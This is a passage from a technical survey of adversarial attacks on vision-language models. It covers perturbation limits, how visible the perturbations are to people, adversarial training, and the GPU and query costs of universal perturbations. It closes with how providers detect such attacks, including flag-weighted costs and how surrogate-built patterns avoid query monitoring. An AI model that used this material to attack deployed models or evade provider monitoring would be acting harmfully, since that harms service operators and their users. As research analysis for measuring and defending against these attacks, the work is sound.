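Researchers mostly take their limits on the size of the change from earlier work. Xie and colleagues used 8/255 because it was the most common setting, and said that it keeps the noise imperceptible. The DO-UAP researchers took 12/255 from earlier work, including that of Fang and colleagues, "to maintain invisibility". Huang and colleagues also took 12/255 partly from Fang and colleagues. *LAMP* justifies 12/255 separately, saying that a larger limit makes the noise easier to see and adds little success. Kim and colleagues treated the limit as a setting to tune, and chose 16/255 because their attack succeeded most often at that value.

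In two studies, people could often see these changes. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), 36 people compared original and altered pictures side by side and rated the difference from 1 (imperceptible) to 3 (perceptible and annoying). The average rating stayed below 2 for limits up to 8 levels but exceeded 2.5 at 16. *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2021) asked groups of eleven people whether pictures of faces had been altered. At 16 levels, most of the group answered correctly for 55 to 95 per cent of the pictures, depending on the attack. For one attack, raising the limit from 10 to 16 levels increased the success rate from 76.0 to 95.6 per cent, but also increased the viewers' accuracy from 47 to 64 per cent.

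Two newer studies disagree about how often people notice changes of 8/255. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) showed 330 people photographs of birds in five versions, from unaltered to 8/255. Most recognised the noise at 4/255 and above, and more than 80 per cent did at 8/255. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026), viewers flagged only 27.4 per cent of altered pictures at 8/255 and 42 per cent at 16/255. The studies used different attacks and pictures, and the bird survey began with examples of the noise. Viewers in the 2026 study also misjudged more of the unaltered pictures at 8/255, so some of the 27.4 per cent were probably guesses.

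The 2026 study also compared four attacks, all at 16/255. Ten people saw 40 pictures and had to choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84 per cent of the pictures from an attack called AnyAttack, but only about 30 per cent of those from the researchers' own. Because everyone had to choose half the pictures, these percentages measure how visible the attacks were relative to each other, not how often a viewer would notice one unprompted. The results still show that attacks with the same pixel limit can differ greatly in visibility.

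Participants in all these studies knew to look for differences or alterations, so someone scrolling through a website would presumably notice less. But the two newer studies used noise fitted to individual pictures, and a universal pattern may be easier to recognise. Huang and colleagues found that their universal patterns resemble buildings mixed with fragments of nonsense text, and that the shapes become clearer as the success rate rises. Someone who reviews many uploads could also learn to spot a recurring pattern.

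### When nobody looks at the picture

Visibility doesn't matter when only software processes the image, as when an agent reads a screenshot. The attacker can then use a garish patch or replace the whole image, and has no reason to keep the change within 16/255. In that case, a low success rate at 8/255 doesn't mean the operator's system is safe.

The limit still helps researchers compare attacks. If two attacks may each change every value by at most 8 levels, a higher success rate isn't simply the result of stronger noise. The limit also helps preserve the picture's meaning. Without it, an attacker could replace a photograph of a dog with one of a cat, and the model would be right to answer "cat". Even a limit of 8/255 doesn't fully guarantee this. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that perturbations of that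 size, made to fool a defended classifier, fairly often affected human perception in a similar way. This informal observation suggests that benchmarks count some defensible answers as errors.

Testing under a pixel limit is a sound way to compare methods, or to compare models under the same method. It is a poor measure of the danger to a system whose inputs nobody inspects. Tests with patches and unrestricted images measure that danger better.

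### Encoders trained to resist

A defender can try to move the whole curve to the right, so that the attacker needs a larger ε for the same success. Adversarial training does this by showing the model perturbed pictures during training. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) sets out the objective of one such method for CLIP's image encoder, called FARE:

$$\min_{\omega}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \big\|g_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i)-g_{\omega}(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|_2^2$$

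For each training picture, the inner step looks for the perturbation that pushes the new encoder's vector furthest from the original encoder's vector for the clean picture. The outer step adjusts the weights ω to reduce that distance. Because the original vectors are the target, the new encoder can replace the old one inside an assistant with little loss of performance on clean pictures.

*Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested an encoder trained this way at 2/255. Its accuracy was 70.6 per cent on clean images, 44.6 per cent under attack at 2/255 and 18.6 per cent at 4/255. Huang and colleagues define success as the share of clean accuracy lost. By that definition, the attack's success rate was 37 per cent at 2/255 and 74 per cent at 4/255. By interpolation, a change of about 2.7/255 would halve the encoder's accuracy.

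Tests of this kind normally fit the noise to each picture. If that noise is close to the most damaging possible, a universal pattern at the same limit should do no more damage. But the universal attacks above mostly use limits of 12/255 or 16/255, six to eight times the limit used in this encoder's training. The steep fall by 4/255 gives little reason to expect much protection at these larger limits.

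*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* shows the loss of clean accuracy in more detail, though for small image classifiers and image-specific attacks. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories. Both kinds of adversarial training used a perturbation limit of 8/255, but the selective kind did not perturb the pixels most important for classification. The values in the last column are interpolated.

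| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Levels needed to halve accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.7% | 39.2% | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Standard adversarial | 74.4% | 68.3% | 62.1% | 49.6% | 28.4% | 6.3 |
| Selective adversarial | 82.3% | 77.7% | 72.4% | 60.2% | 35.1% | 7.0 |

Standard adversarial training made the attacker use seven times as many levels, but it lowered clean accuracy by 17 points. The ordinary network's collapse at or below 4/255 also fits the explanation DO-UAP gives for its weaker result at that limit, that one small pattern can't suit many different pictures. A stricter test would run both kinds of attack on the same CLIP model.

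Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much more on a harder task, telling 200 species of bird apart. Standard adversarial training cut the clean accuracy of another network, ResNet-50, from 73.7 to 34.6 per cent, while selective training kept it at 57.2 per cent. Under attack, the two methods were about equally accurate at 4/255, but at 8/255 selective training scored only 1.6 per cent against 4.6 for standard training. The area under the accuracy curve from 0 to 8/255 is 20.5 for selective training and 16.0 for standard training, so this measure alone does not show that standard training does better at 8/255.

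These drawbacks may not apply to FARE, which starts from a large pre-trained encoder and in this case was trained against much fainter noise. However, clean and robust accuracy still conflict in CLIP. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes a better balance between the two as a key aim of research.

Hardening a model can also make attacks more conspicuous. *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2019) observed that visible artefacts appear when an attack has to succeed reliably against robust networks. But an attacker can switch to another kind of change. Huang and colleagues found that adversarial training didn't make encoders robust to L2-limited universal patterns or to patches, so a defender who has made L∞-limited attacks less successful still has to measure the other kinds.

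## What does it cost to make a universal perturbation?

The fixed cost of a universal attack is mostly computing time, which researchers report as hours on a graphics processor (GPU). Published times for one pattern range from about three hours to more than five days, depending mostly on how many times the attacker goes through the training images and whether the optimisation has to run the language model.

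### Two ways to make the pattern

An attacker can optimise the pattern directly by gradient descent, as described earlier, or train a second neural network, called a generator, to output the pattern. Training adjusts the generator's weights, which changes the pattern it outputs.

Fang and colleagues chose a generator for their attack, C-PGC (ICCV 2025), after an older generator method beat directly optimised patterns in their preliminary tests. C-PGC's generator starts from a fixed 3 × 3 grid of random numbers and enlarges it in layers to the size of an image, while also taking in the text vectors of the current picture's captions. At each training step, the program adds the output to the picture, makes copies at five sizes with some random noise, and computes two losses. One pushes the attacked picture's vector away from its own captions and towards the captions in a random batch that fit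 it worst. The other pushes the attacked picture's vector away from that of the unaltered picture. A second generator produces the substitute word in the same way. Fang and colleagues trained for 40 passes over 30,000 captioned images.

DO-UAP, the method of *Efficient and Effective Universal Adversarial Attack against Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, uses the usual gradient descent without a generator. At each step it brightens the pictures slightly and moves δ by a tenth of the budget. The loss again has two parts, one that breaks the match between picture and caption and one that moves each away from its own original vector. On a CLIP model, average success over text and image retrieval was 89.8 per cent without the second part, 92.8 per cent with it, and 94.4 per cent with the brightness change as well. Direct optimisation may therefore have looked weak in earlier work because of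 the loss rather than the lack of a generator.

Later work still optimises the pattern directly. *Asymmetric Relational-Geometry Driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Models* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this with an update rule modelled on Adam, a common training algorithm, to reach a good pattern in fewer steps.

### Where the 23-fold saving comes from

DO-UAP claims a 23-fold saving in time over C-PGC. Both methods ran on an Nvidia A100 data-centre GPU and made one pattern for each of six models. Each pattern was tested on the model it was made for. The table gives the averages for Flickr30K.

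| Method | Passes over the data | Hours per pattern | Text retrieval, success | Image retrieval, success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-PGC | 40 | 134.19 | 88.5% | 90.5% |
| C-PGC | 2 | 6.71 | 83.7% | 85.7% |
| DO-UAP | 2 | 5.83 | 93.5% | 93.4% |

The advertised speedup is 134.19 hours / 5.83 hours = 23. But C-PGC is 20 times faster with 2 passes than with 40, so changing the method contributes only a factor of 1.15. Of the 128.4 hours saved, 127.5 come from the shorter schedule. In eleven of the twelve pairings of model and dataset, the time for 40 passes is exactly 20 times the time for 2, so the researchers probably measured one schedule and calculated the other.

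With 2 passes, C-PGC loses 4.8 percentage points of success in text retrieval and 4.9 in image retrieval. The loss varies by model. On BLIP, text-retrieval success falls from 80.6 to 69.9 per cent, while on the CLIP model with a transformer encoder, the short run does slightly better than the long one. Nobody reported results for schedules in between, but 5 or 10 passes might recover most of the loss in a fraction of the 134 hours.

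DO-UAP's advantage over C-PGC is a higher success rate in about the same time. With 2 passes each, DO-UAP leads by 9.7 points in text retrieval and 7.8 in image retrieval. On MSCOCO, another collection of captioned photographs, the lead shrinks to 3.5 and 5.3 points, and C-PGC with 40 passes does slightly better than DO-UAP.

Results for single models are less reliable than these averages. Fang and colleagues report a text-retrieval success rate of 96.5 per cent for C-PGC on the CLIP model with a convolutional encoder, but the DO-UAP paper reports 82.1 per cent from its own run of the method. On BLIP, Fang and colleagues report the lower figure, 71.8 per cent against 80.6 per cent. Their average over all six models is 89.3 per cent, close to the DO-UAP paper's 88.5 per cent. The differences on single models may come from chance or from details of the code, but they are larger than many of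 the gaps between methods.

### Attacking part of the encoder

Kim and colleagues reduce the compute needed for each step by attacking only some of the encoder's internal vectors, a method they call VEV-UAP in the 2026 version of their paper. In each transformer layer, the encoder computes a query, a key and a value vector for every patch of the picture. The match between one patch's query and another's key sets the attention weight, which is how much the first patch draws on the content in the second patch's value.

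To find the weak point, Kim and colleagues made separate universal patterns against the queries, keys, values and attention weights, each in the early, middle, late and then all layers. On LLaVA-1.5, the pattern against the middle-layer values changed 93.6 per cent of short answers, while the pattern against the values in all layers changed only 21.8 per cent. The middle-layer values were also the best target on InstructBLIP and Qwen2.5-VL, although the middle-layer queries came within four points there. Kim and colleagues think that the robust layers dilute the attack when the loss averages over all layers. For the CLIP encoder, they chose layers 14 to 17.

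A pattern for LLaVA-1.5 then took 3.19 hours, while attacks that optimise through the whole model took 20.42 hours, 6.4 times as long. Here too, most of the reduction comes from leaving out the language model. Three other attacks that use only the encoder took between 3.55 and 3.67 hours, so leaving out the language model accounts for a factor of about 5.7 and choosing the layers for only about 1.1. The computation doesn't use the layers after the 17th, but the gradient still has to pass back through all the earlier layers to reach the pixels. As with DO-UAP, the larger benefit is a higher success rate. VEV-UAP changed 96.1 per cent of LLaVA-1.5's short answers, compared with 25 to 30 per cent for the three other encoder attacks.

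The 3.19 hours cover all three passes over the 200,000 photographs. Success peaked at the second pass for InstructBLIP, the third for LLaVA-1.5 and the fifth for Qwen2.5-VL, but it hardly changed after the second. Stopping after two passes would save an attacker about an hour. Kim and colleagues did not show that the attack needs 200,000 images. C-PGC and DO-UAP used 30,000 for retrieval and just under 17,000 for visual grounding.

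VEV-UAP can use any photographs, whereas C-PGC and DO-UAP also need captions. The images don't have to come from the collection under attack, although it can help if they do. DO-UAP patterns made on Flickr30K worked as well on MSCOCO as patterns made on MSCOCO itself. When patterns made on MSCOCO were used on Flickr30K, average success fell from about 93 per cent to 86 per cent in text retrieval and 88 per cent in image retrieval.

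### The break-even number of images

As before, a universal attack on N images costs F + N·m (fixed plus marginal cost) and an image-specific attack costs N·c. The break-even point of F/(c − m) images assumes that both succeed equally often. Usually they don't, so the fairer comparison is the cost per successful image. Let the universal attack succeed on a share *s*ᵤ of images and the image-specific attack on a share *s*ᵢ. The costs per success are equal when

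$$\frac{F+Nm}{N s_u}=\frac{c}{s_i}\quad\Rightarrow\quad N^{*}=\frac{F}{c\,\dfrac{s_u}{s_i}-m}$$

If the universal attack succeeds half as often and m is negligible, N* doubles. If *s*ᵤ/*s*ᵢ is no larger than m/c, the universal attack never breaks even.

Timings for the model ALBEF, which matches images with text, allow a worked example. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports that the image-specific attack SGA took 0.83 hours to process Flickr30K on an RTX 3090, a consumer GPU. If the run covered the 1,000 images of the standard test set, SGA took 3.0 seconds per image. Its success rate in text retrieval was 99.9 per cent. The table compares these figures with the A100 hours and success rates of the universal attacks on ALBEF. It sets m to zero and, for now, treats an hour on either GPU as equivalent.

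| Universal attack | Hours | Success | N* at equal success | N* at the measured success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DO-UAP | 6.84 | 94.5% | 8,200 | 8,700 |
| C-PGC, 2 passes | 7.68 | 87.7% | 9,300 | 10,500 |
| C-PGC, 40 passes | 153.52 | 90.2% | 185,000 | 205,000 |

The success rates barely affect this calculation because all of them are high. If DO-UAP's pattern worked on only half the images, it would need about 16,500 images to break even. The calculation also doesn't account for SGA reaching its success rate with fainter noise (8/255 versus 12/255).

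An attacker who has to spoil every image could apply the universal pattern first and run the image-specific attack only on the failures. That costs F + N·m + N(1 − *s*ᵤ)c, which is less than N·c once N exceeds F/(*s*ᵤc − m), or about 8,700 images for DO-UAP. The attacker must be able to tell which images failed, which takes one query per check on a closed model.

The result depends heavily on the image-specific attack used for comparison. The newest attack timed on the same GPU takes 4.40 hours instead of 0.83 because it is designed to transfer to other models, and DO-UAP breaks even with it at about 1,600 images. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, an attack through the encoder of Qwen2.5-VL-3B takes about 100 seconds per image on an H100, a newer data-centre GPU. A universal pattern that took 3.19 hours to make would break even with that attack after only 115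 images, although the encoders and possibly the GPUs differ.

Even for a single attack, c depends on how often the attack succeeds. *Mind the Spike* (2026) describes an image-specific attack that stops as soon as it works. On a model with 4 billion parameters, a successful attack takes a second or two and a failed one takes about 20 seconds, because a failed attack runs for the maximum number of steps. At 1.5 seconds per success, the average is 3.4 seconds per image if 90 per cent of attacks succeed and 10.8 seconds if half do. A universal attack therefore compares best with image-specific attacks that often fail, provided it does not fail on the same images.

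Much of this variation follows from the number of times each attack runs an image through the network. Suppose every such run, forwards and backwards, costs the same. If the universal attack makes E passes over D images and the image-specific attack takes T steps per image, then

$$N^{*}\approx\frac{E\,D}{T}$$

DO-UAP makes 2 passes over 30,000 images, and SGA takes 10 steps per image, so DO-UAP breaks even at 6,000 attacked images. That is fairly close to the 8,200 calculated from the measured times. Against an attack that takes 300 steps per image, the same schedule would break even at 200 images.

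Faster image-specific attacks raise the threshold again. In *Beyond Random Starts*, Shahgir, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained a generator, SPARK, that gives such attacks a better starting point than random noise. With SPARK, PRAFAttack reached 63.4 per cent success in 50 steps, compared with 61.6 per cent in 300 steps from a random start. If the image-specific attack takes only 50 steps, a universal attack with DO-UAP's schedule would need 1,200 images instead of 200 to reach the threshold, leaving aside the compute used to train SPARK.

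### What the hours leave out

The published hours are for a single successful run with settings that the researchers had already found. DO-UAP reports results for sixteen combinations of loss weight, step size and image alteration on one CLIP model. If each run took the 3.80 hours it gives for this model, the search took about 61 hours. The researchers also compared the settings on the same test images used for the final success rates, which probably makes those rates slightly too high.

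Kim and colleagues' search for the weakest layers was larger still, requiring sixteen patterns per encoder and five passes over the data for each. At the speed of the main run, the search would take about 85 hours for the CLIP encoder, or 27 times the advertised 3.19 hours. An attacker who copies the published settings for the same encoder can skip the search, but a new encoder might require a new one.

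Choosing a surrogate takes extra time when the attacker doesn't know the victim model. Making one DO-UAP pattern on each of the six models to see which works best would take 35 hours, instead of 5.83 for one model.

A universal attacker also loses more from a failed run, because a pattern that turns out too weak wastes all of F, while a failed image-specific attack wastes only the time spent on one picture. If only a share *q* of runs produces a usable pattern, the expected fixed cost is F/*q*. None of these researchers reports *q*, though the two very different results for C-PGC on the same CLIP model suggest that it can matter.

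Some reported training times are hard to interpret. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* gives a "training time" of 553 seconds on an L40S GPU for a method that makes 100 passes over the data. Making one perturbation takes about nine minutes if that figure covers the whole run, or about 15 hours if it covers a single pass.

None of these figures include human labour. Someone has to collect and clean the images, get the code to run, pick the surrogate and look at the results. Published code and public datasets reduce this work a lot, so the cost may be much lower for a later attacker than for the researchers who developed the method.

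### From hours to operations or money

GPUs differ in how much work they do per hour, but the ALBEF example divides A100 hours by RTX 3090 hours as if the two were equal in speed and price. If the A100 does this job *r* times as fast, the universal attack used *r* times as much computation as the table assumes, and every break-even number is *r* times as large. With *r* = 2, DO-UAP would need about 16,500 images at equal success. Kim and colleagues don't name their GPU, so nobody can convert their 3.19 hours, but the ratio to 20.42 is still meaningful if they used the same machine for both.

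Counting arithmetic operations avoids the problem. A run of *t* seconds on a GPU with a peak speed of *P* operations per second performs

$$W=u\,P\,t$$

operations, where *u* is the share of the peak speed that the program achieves. Since *u* is rarely known, it is better to count the operations from the design of the network. Shahgir and colleagues do this for image-specific attacks. PRAFAttack needs 57.0 trillion operations per image, and SPARK used on its own needs 0.373 trillion, about 150 times fewer. SPARK is not a universal attack, because it computes a new perturbation for every image, but its cost has the same form F + N·m, with its training as F. It succeeded on 53.4 per cent of new images from familiar categories, compared with PRAFAttack's 61.6 per cent. On a different dataset the rates were 19.9 and 43.0 per cent.

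The same counts show that comparing attacks by steps can be misleading. Three of the attacks run for 300 steps each, but two need about 57 trillion operations each per image, while the third, MAttack-V2, needs 1,366 trillion because it processes ten crops of the image and several target images at every step. The estimate E·D/T is therefore reliable only when a step takes a similar amount of computation in both attacks.

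Two attacks with the same operation count can cost different amounts to run. A program that leaves the GPU idle half the time has to rent it for twice as long as one that keeps it busy, and a job that needs a lot of memory needs a more expensive GPU. SGA used 10.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a consumer GPU, while the runs in *Mind the Spike* used a data-centre GPU with 183 gigabytes. The rental cost reflects both idle time and memory, but prices change over time and differ between providers, so the cost needs to be reported with the GPU model, the hours and the date of the price.

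If an A100-hour costs $2, an average DO-UAP pattern would cost about $12, a 40-pass C-PGC pattern $268, and the sixteen DO-UAP settings about $120. One week of a skilled engineer's pay would exceed all three combined. An attacker who needs only one pattern may therefore care less about the 23-fold difference in GPU time than about whether working code is available.

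## How many queries does an attack need?

An attacker who can only query the victim model uses mostly queries, rather than GPU hours, to make a universal perturbation. The best-known universal attack of this kind on VLMs used 70,000 queries to make one patch.

### Finding a direction from answers alone

Without the weights, the attacker estimates the gradient by trying small random changes and noting which ones help. Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, give the estimate that several attacks on image classifiers use. In slightly different notation, it is

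$$\hat g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi(x+\sigma u_i)\,u_i$$

where x is the current image, each uᵢ is a random direction and σ is a small step. The function φ is +1 if the model's answer meets the attacker's criterion and −1 if it doesn't. The sum therefore adds the changes that worked and subtracts those that failed. Whatever the successful changes have in common survives the averaging, and most of the rest cancels out. This only works near the boundary between success and failure. If all n answers are the same, the average is just noise.

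Each answer gives the attacker at most one bit of information, while an image has a great many values to adjust. If the boundary is roughly flat and n is much smaller than the number of values d, the cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi d}}$$

With 100 queries, the cosine is about 0.02 for a 224 × 224 pixel picture (150,528 values) and 0.07 for a 64 × 64 patch (12,288 values). Both estimates are almost at right angles to the best direction, so the attacker has to take many small steps. An equally good estimate takes about 12 times as many queries for the whole picture as for the patch.

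An assistant answers in sentences, so the attacker also needs a program that turns each answer into a score or a yes-or-no result. Random variation in the answers further raises the number of queries needed.

### Why universality multiplies the count

Because the universal objective averages over images and prompts, the attacker has to test each random change on many of them. With T iterations, S random changes per iteration, N images and M prompts, the number of queries is

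$$Q=T\times S\times N\times M$$

Assuming 100 iterations, 10 changes per iteration, 20 images and 3 prompts, the universal attack needs 60,000 queries. An image-specific attack with the same schedule needs 1,000 queries for one image and one prompt. Measured in queries, the universal attack breaks even at 60 images, which is the number of images times the number of prompts (N × M). If the image-specific attack must also cover all three prompts, the break-even point falls to 20 images, the number used to make the pattern.

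The attacker can lower the count by testing each change on a random subset of the image-prompt pairs. Using 10 pairs instead of 60 reduces the total to 10,000 queries, but the estimates vary more from one iteration to the next.

Providers publish what such requests cost. According to Anthropic's *Vision* guide, Claude models divide a picture into blocks of 28 × 28 pixels and count each block as one token, so a picture of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels uses 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. The table combines this count with the token prices on Anthropic's *Pricing* page in December 2026, assuming a question of 20 tokens and an answer of 50.

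| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | Image fee, per 1,000 queries | Total for 60,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10.37 | $752 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5.18 | $376 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.13 | $9.40 |

The most expensive model costs 80 times as much as the cheapest, so a query count gives little idea of the dollar cost unless the model is named. Smaller images also lower the cost. A 224 × 224 image uses only 64 tokens, which reduces the bill on Opus 5.5 from $376 to about $80, most of it for the answers. Anthropic also halves its prices for requests sent in batches for later processing. These costs are for 60,000 queries, whether or not the attack works.

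### An early case with 70,000 queries

*Pandora's Box* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) presents an early universal attack on VLMs that relies only on queries. The attacker sees the text of the model's answer but not the token probabilities. The attack places one patch of 64 × 64 pixels at a fixed position on every image to make the model give a chosen answer, usually "Unknown", to any question.

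A judge function scores each answer y against the target y′:

$$J(y,y')=1-\cos\big(g(y),\,g(y')\big)$$

Here g is Sentence-BERT, a small language model that turns a sentence into a vector. A random change to the patch counts as helpful if the average cosine similarity over the tasks exceeds 0.55. Sentence-BERT runs on the attacker's side, so it adds no queries to the victim.

Liu, Yang and colleagues allowed 70,000 queries and used 500 images, each with one prompt from each of three tasks: classification, captioning and question answering. Testing a single change on all 1,500 image-prompt pairs would take 1,500 queries, so the limit would allow only 46 changes, very few for a patch with 12,288 values. The attack probably tested each change on a small part of the pool, but they don't break the total down into iterations and changes. Choosing the patch's position and starting pattern also used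 some of the queries and took 1.3 of the 4.9 GPU hours.

On LLaVA-1.5 with photographs from MSCOCO, the average similarity to "Unknown" rose from 0.43 without the patch to 0.83 with it. These are similarity scores, not success rates, so dividing 70,000 by them doesn't give the number of queries per success.

The experiments varied the number of images, the number of tasks and the size of the patch, but not the number of queries. On pictures generated by DALL-E 3, the score for LLaVA-1.5 was 0.756 with 100 images, 0.803 with 300 and 0.837 with 500. If the total stayed at 70,000 queries throughout, the attack did better with more images and fewer queries per image. These results don't show whether 10,000 queries would have done nearly as well, or 200,000 much better.

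The patch also generalized less well across images than across questions. A patch made on MSCOCO photographs scored 0.624 on the DALL-E 3 pictures, compared with 0.459 for the unaltered pictures. This gain was less than half that of a patch made on the DALL-E 3 pictures themselves. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of picture the victim will receive may therefore need to make several patches or use a broader image pool.

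All four victims were open models that the researchers ran themselves, despite the term "real-world" in the paper's title. The researchers paid no query fees and faced no account limits. At the prices and request size assumed above, 70,000 queries would cost $438 on Opus 5.5.

### What MMAS counts as a query

In *Unveiling the Fragility of Vision-Language Models*, presented at AAAI, Fang, Fang and Wang (2026) describe a later attack called MMAS. It changes the image and the text together, and they say it uses only queries to the model.

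The paper states a query count, again 70,000, but its other settings don't add up to that number. With 100 iterations, a batch of 16 image-text pairs and 10 random changes per iteration, the attack would send 16,000 queries. If the image and the text each need 10 changes, plus one unchanged request for comparison, the total is 33,600. Reaching 70,000 would take about 44 queries per pair in every iteration. The reported times also differ. The paper gives an average of 12 hours per model and dataset in one place, and 6 minutes to generate an adversarial sample in another. To handle 70,000 queries in 6 minutes, one GPU would have to answer 194 per second. The 6 minutes may cover something smaller than the full attack, but the paper's query count isn't reliable enough for a cost-efficiency comparison.

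A more basic problem with the access claim is that MMAS adds a vector to the question's embedding, the list of numbers into which the model converts the text, rather than replacing words in the question. A customer of a closed service can send text but can't alter the embedding, and an altered embedding generally doesn't correspond to any sentence that the customer could type instead. The stated loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the target text. A service that returns only text doesn't provide that probability either, and the paper's threat model rules out access to it.

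As described, MMAS needs access to part of the model, so it doesn't fit the query-only setting. One experiment comes closer by leaving out the text attack. On LLaVA and the DALL-E 3 pictures, this lowers the average similarity from 0.872 to 0.693, compared with 0.424 for unaltered inputs. Liu, Yang and colleagues report 0.837 for their patch on the same model and the same kind of pictures, although the target phrases and question sets differ. Fang, Fang and Wang also tested commercial models, but they used examples made on LLaVA, so those results measure transfer and don't show how many queries an attack on a closed model needs.

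### Queries to success, and the runs that fail

Both of these attacks were tested with a fixed number of queries, so each result gives one point on a curve of success against queries. Other researchers run each attack until it succeeds and report the mean or median number of queries. A few long runs can raise the mean a lot but hardly affect the median, so the mean is better for estimating the total cost of many runs and the median for describing a typical run.

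Failed runs complicate both measures. Researchers stop an attack at some maximum, and the runs that reach it without success have no "queries to success". Leaving them out makes an attack look cheaper, because only the easy cases remain. Suppose two image-specific attacks may each use up to 1,000 queries per image. Attack A succeeds on 40 per cent of images after 200 queries on average, and attack B on 90 per cent after 400. By the mean over successes, A costs half as much as B. But the attacker also pays for the failures. With a success rate s, a mean of q̄ queries over successful runs and a maximum of Q_max, the number of queries per success is

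$$\frac{s\,\bar q+(1-s)\,Q_{\max}}{s}=\bar q+\frac{1-s}{s}\,Q_{\max}$$

This gives 1,700 queries for A and 511 for B, so B needs far fewer queries. The median can include failures without any formula if each is counted as a run that took more than 1,000 queries. B's median is then an exact number, while A's is "more than 1,000" because over half of its runs failed.

In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) avoid the problem in another way, by counting the queries an attack needs before the median perturbation over all test images is small enough. Images on which the attack does badly still count, because they also have a perturbation of some size. At one L2 limit, image-specific attacks on an ordinary classifier needed between 1,752 and 9,731 queries. The attack RayS needed 328 at an L∞ limit of 8/255. An early attack of this type had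 needed more than 100,000.

Each run of a universal attack produces one pattern, which may work on some images and fail on others, so the researcher has to define success for the pattern as a whole, for instance as fooling the model on at least half of a set of new images. Estimating the median query count then takes many complete runs, at tens of thousands of queries each. A curve showing how well the pattern works on new images after 1,000, 10,000 and 70,000 queries would take far fewer queries to produce, because one run supplies all the points. The queries used to test the pattern belong in a separate count, unless the attacker needs those tests to decide when to stop.

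### When some queries cost more than others

A provider charges the same fee for a request that looks harmless and one that looks suspicious, but the second may also cost the attacker an account. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore propose a weighted cost:

$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where c₀ is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged the extra cost of one that the system flags. They studied filters for forbidden content, where the attacker starts from a picture that the filter catches and alters it until it passes. At least half of the queries in existing attacks were flagged, and up to 84 per cent in one of them.

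The weight given to flagged queries can change which attack is more efficient. Against a commercial detector of explicit images, the original RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged. A variant designed to cause fewer flags needed 311, with 79 flagged. The original is more efficient if flags carry no extra weight, but the variant is more efficient if each flag counts as more than about 0.9 of an extra query. If a platform restricted each account after seven violations, the original would use up about 25 accounts and the variant 12.

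It is uncertain how much worse a flagged query is for the attacker than an ordinary one. Debenedetti and colleagues guessed 1,000 to 10,000 times worse, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter. Salmani and colleagues later objected that ordinary queries add up as well. In their example, a platform suspends an account after 10 flagged posts and allows 2,400 posts a day, and the attacker opens a new account on reaching either limit. One flag then uses up as much of an account's allowance as 240 ordinary posts. An attack with 100 flagged and a million unflagged queries would use 10 accounts because of the flags and about 400 because of the daily limit. Both papers report both counts, so readers can apply their own ratio.

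The 60,000-query example on Opus 5.5 costs $376 in fees. If the provider closes an account after 10 flagged requests and a new account costs the attacker $20 (both assumed figures), each flag adds $2. At that rate, flagging 188 requests, or 0.3 per cent of the total, would double the cost of the attack. A provider that can recognise even a small share of an attack's queries may therefore raise the attack's cost more than a large price increase would, without charging honest customers more.

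The shares of queries flagged by content filters don't carry over to VLMs. An attacker who asks harmless questions about ordinary photographs with a patch in one corner may never trigger a filter for forbidden content. Neither Liu, Yang and colleagues nor Fang, Fang and Wang report how many of their queries a provider would have flagged, so the weighted cost of their attacks is unknown.

### What the provider can limit and detect

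A rate limit sets a minimum duration for the attack but doesn't identify anyone. Anthropic, for example, sets limits by usage tier, with higher limits for larger customers. At an assumed 50 requests a minute, 60,000 queries take 20 hours. At 5 a minute, they take more than eight days, but a legitimate customer's job of the same size would take just as long.

Providers can also detect an attack by how similar its queries are. An attack that estimates directions from answers has to send many inputs that differ only slightly, and a universal attack also repeats nearly the same patch on many pictures. A monitoring system can store a compact fingerprint of each request and raise an alarm when too many new requests resemble earlier ones. Ordinary customers send similar pictures too, such as frames from a fixed camera, so the provider has to weigh missed attacks against false alarms. *Taking off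 the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that an alarm can lead to rate limits, block lists or a review by staff, and that even a few hundred bad queries are enough to alert defenders.

There is little evidence on VLMs. Liu, Yang and colleagues tested their patch against two published detectors of repeated queries and reported success rates of 86 and 75 per cent. They don't give the success rate without a detector in the same test, so the effect of the detectors is unclear. They also don't say how many queries the attack sent before the first alarm, which is the figure a provider needs most. If a detector reliably stops an attack after 500 queries, the relevant result for that service is how well a pattern works after 500 queries, not after 70,000.

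### Attacks that send no queries

An attacker can avoid this monitoring by building the pattern on surrogate models, because the victim model receives no queries until the pattern is in use. Debenedetti and colleagues note that such attacks raise no flags during preparation but succeed less often because they aren't fitted to the victim.

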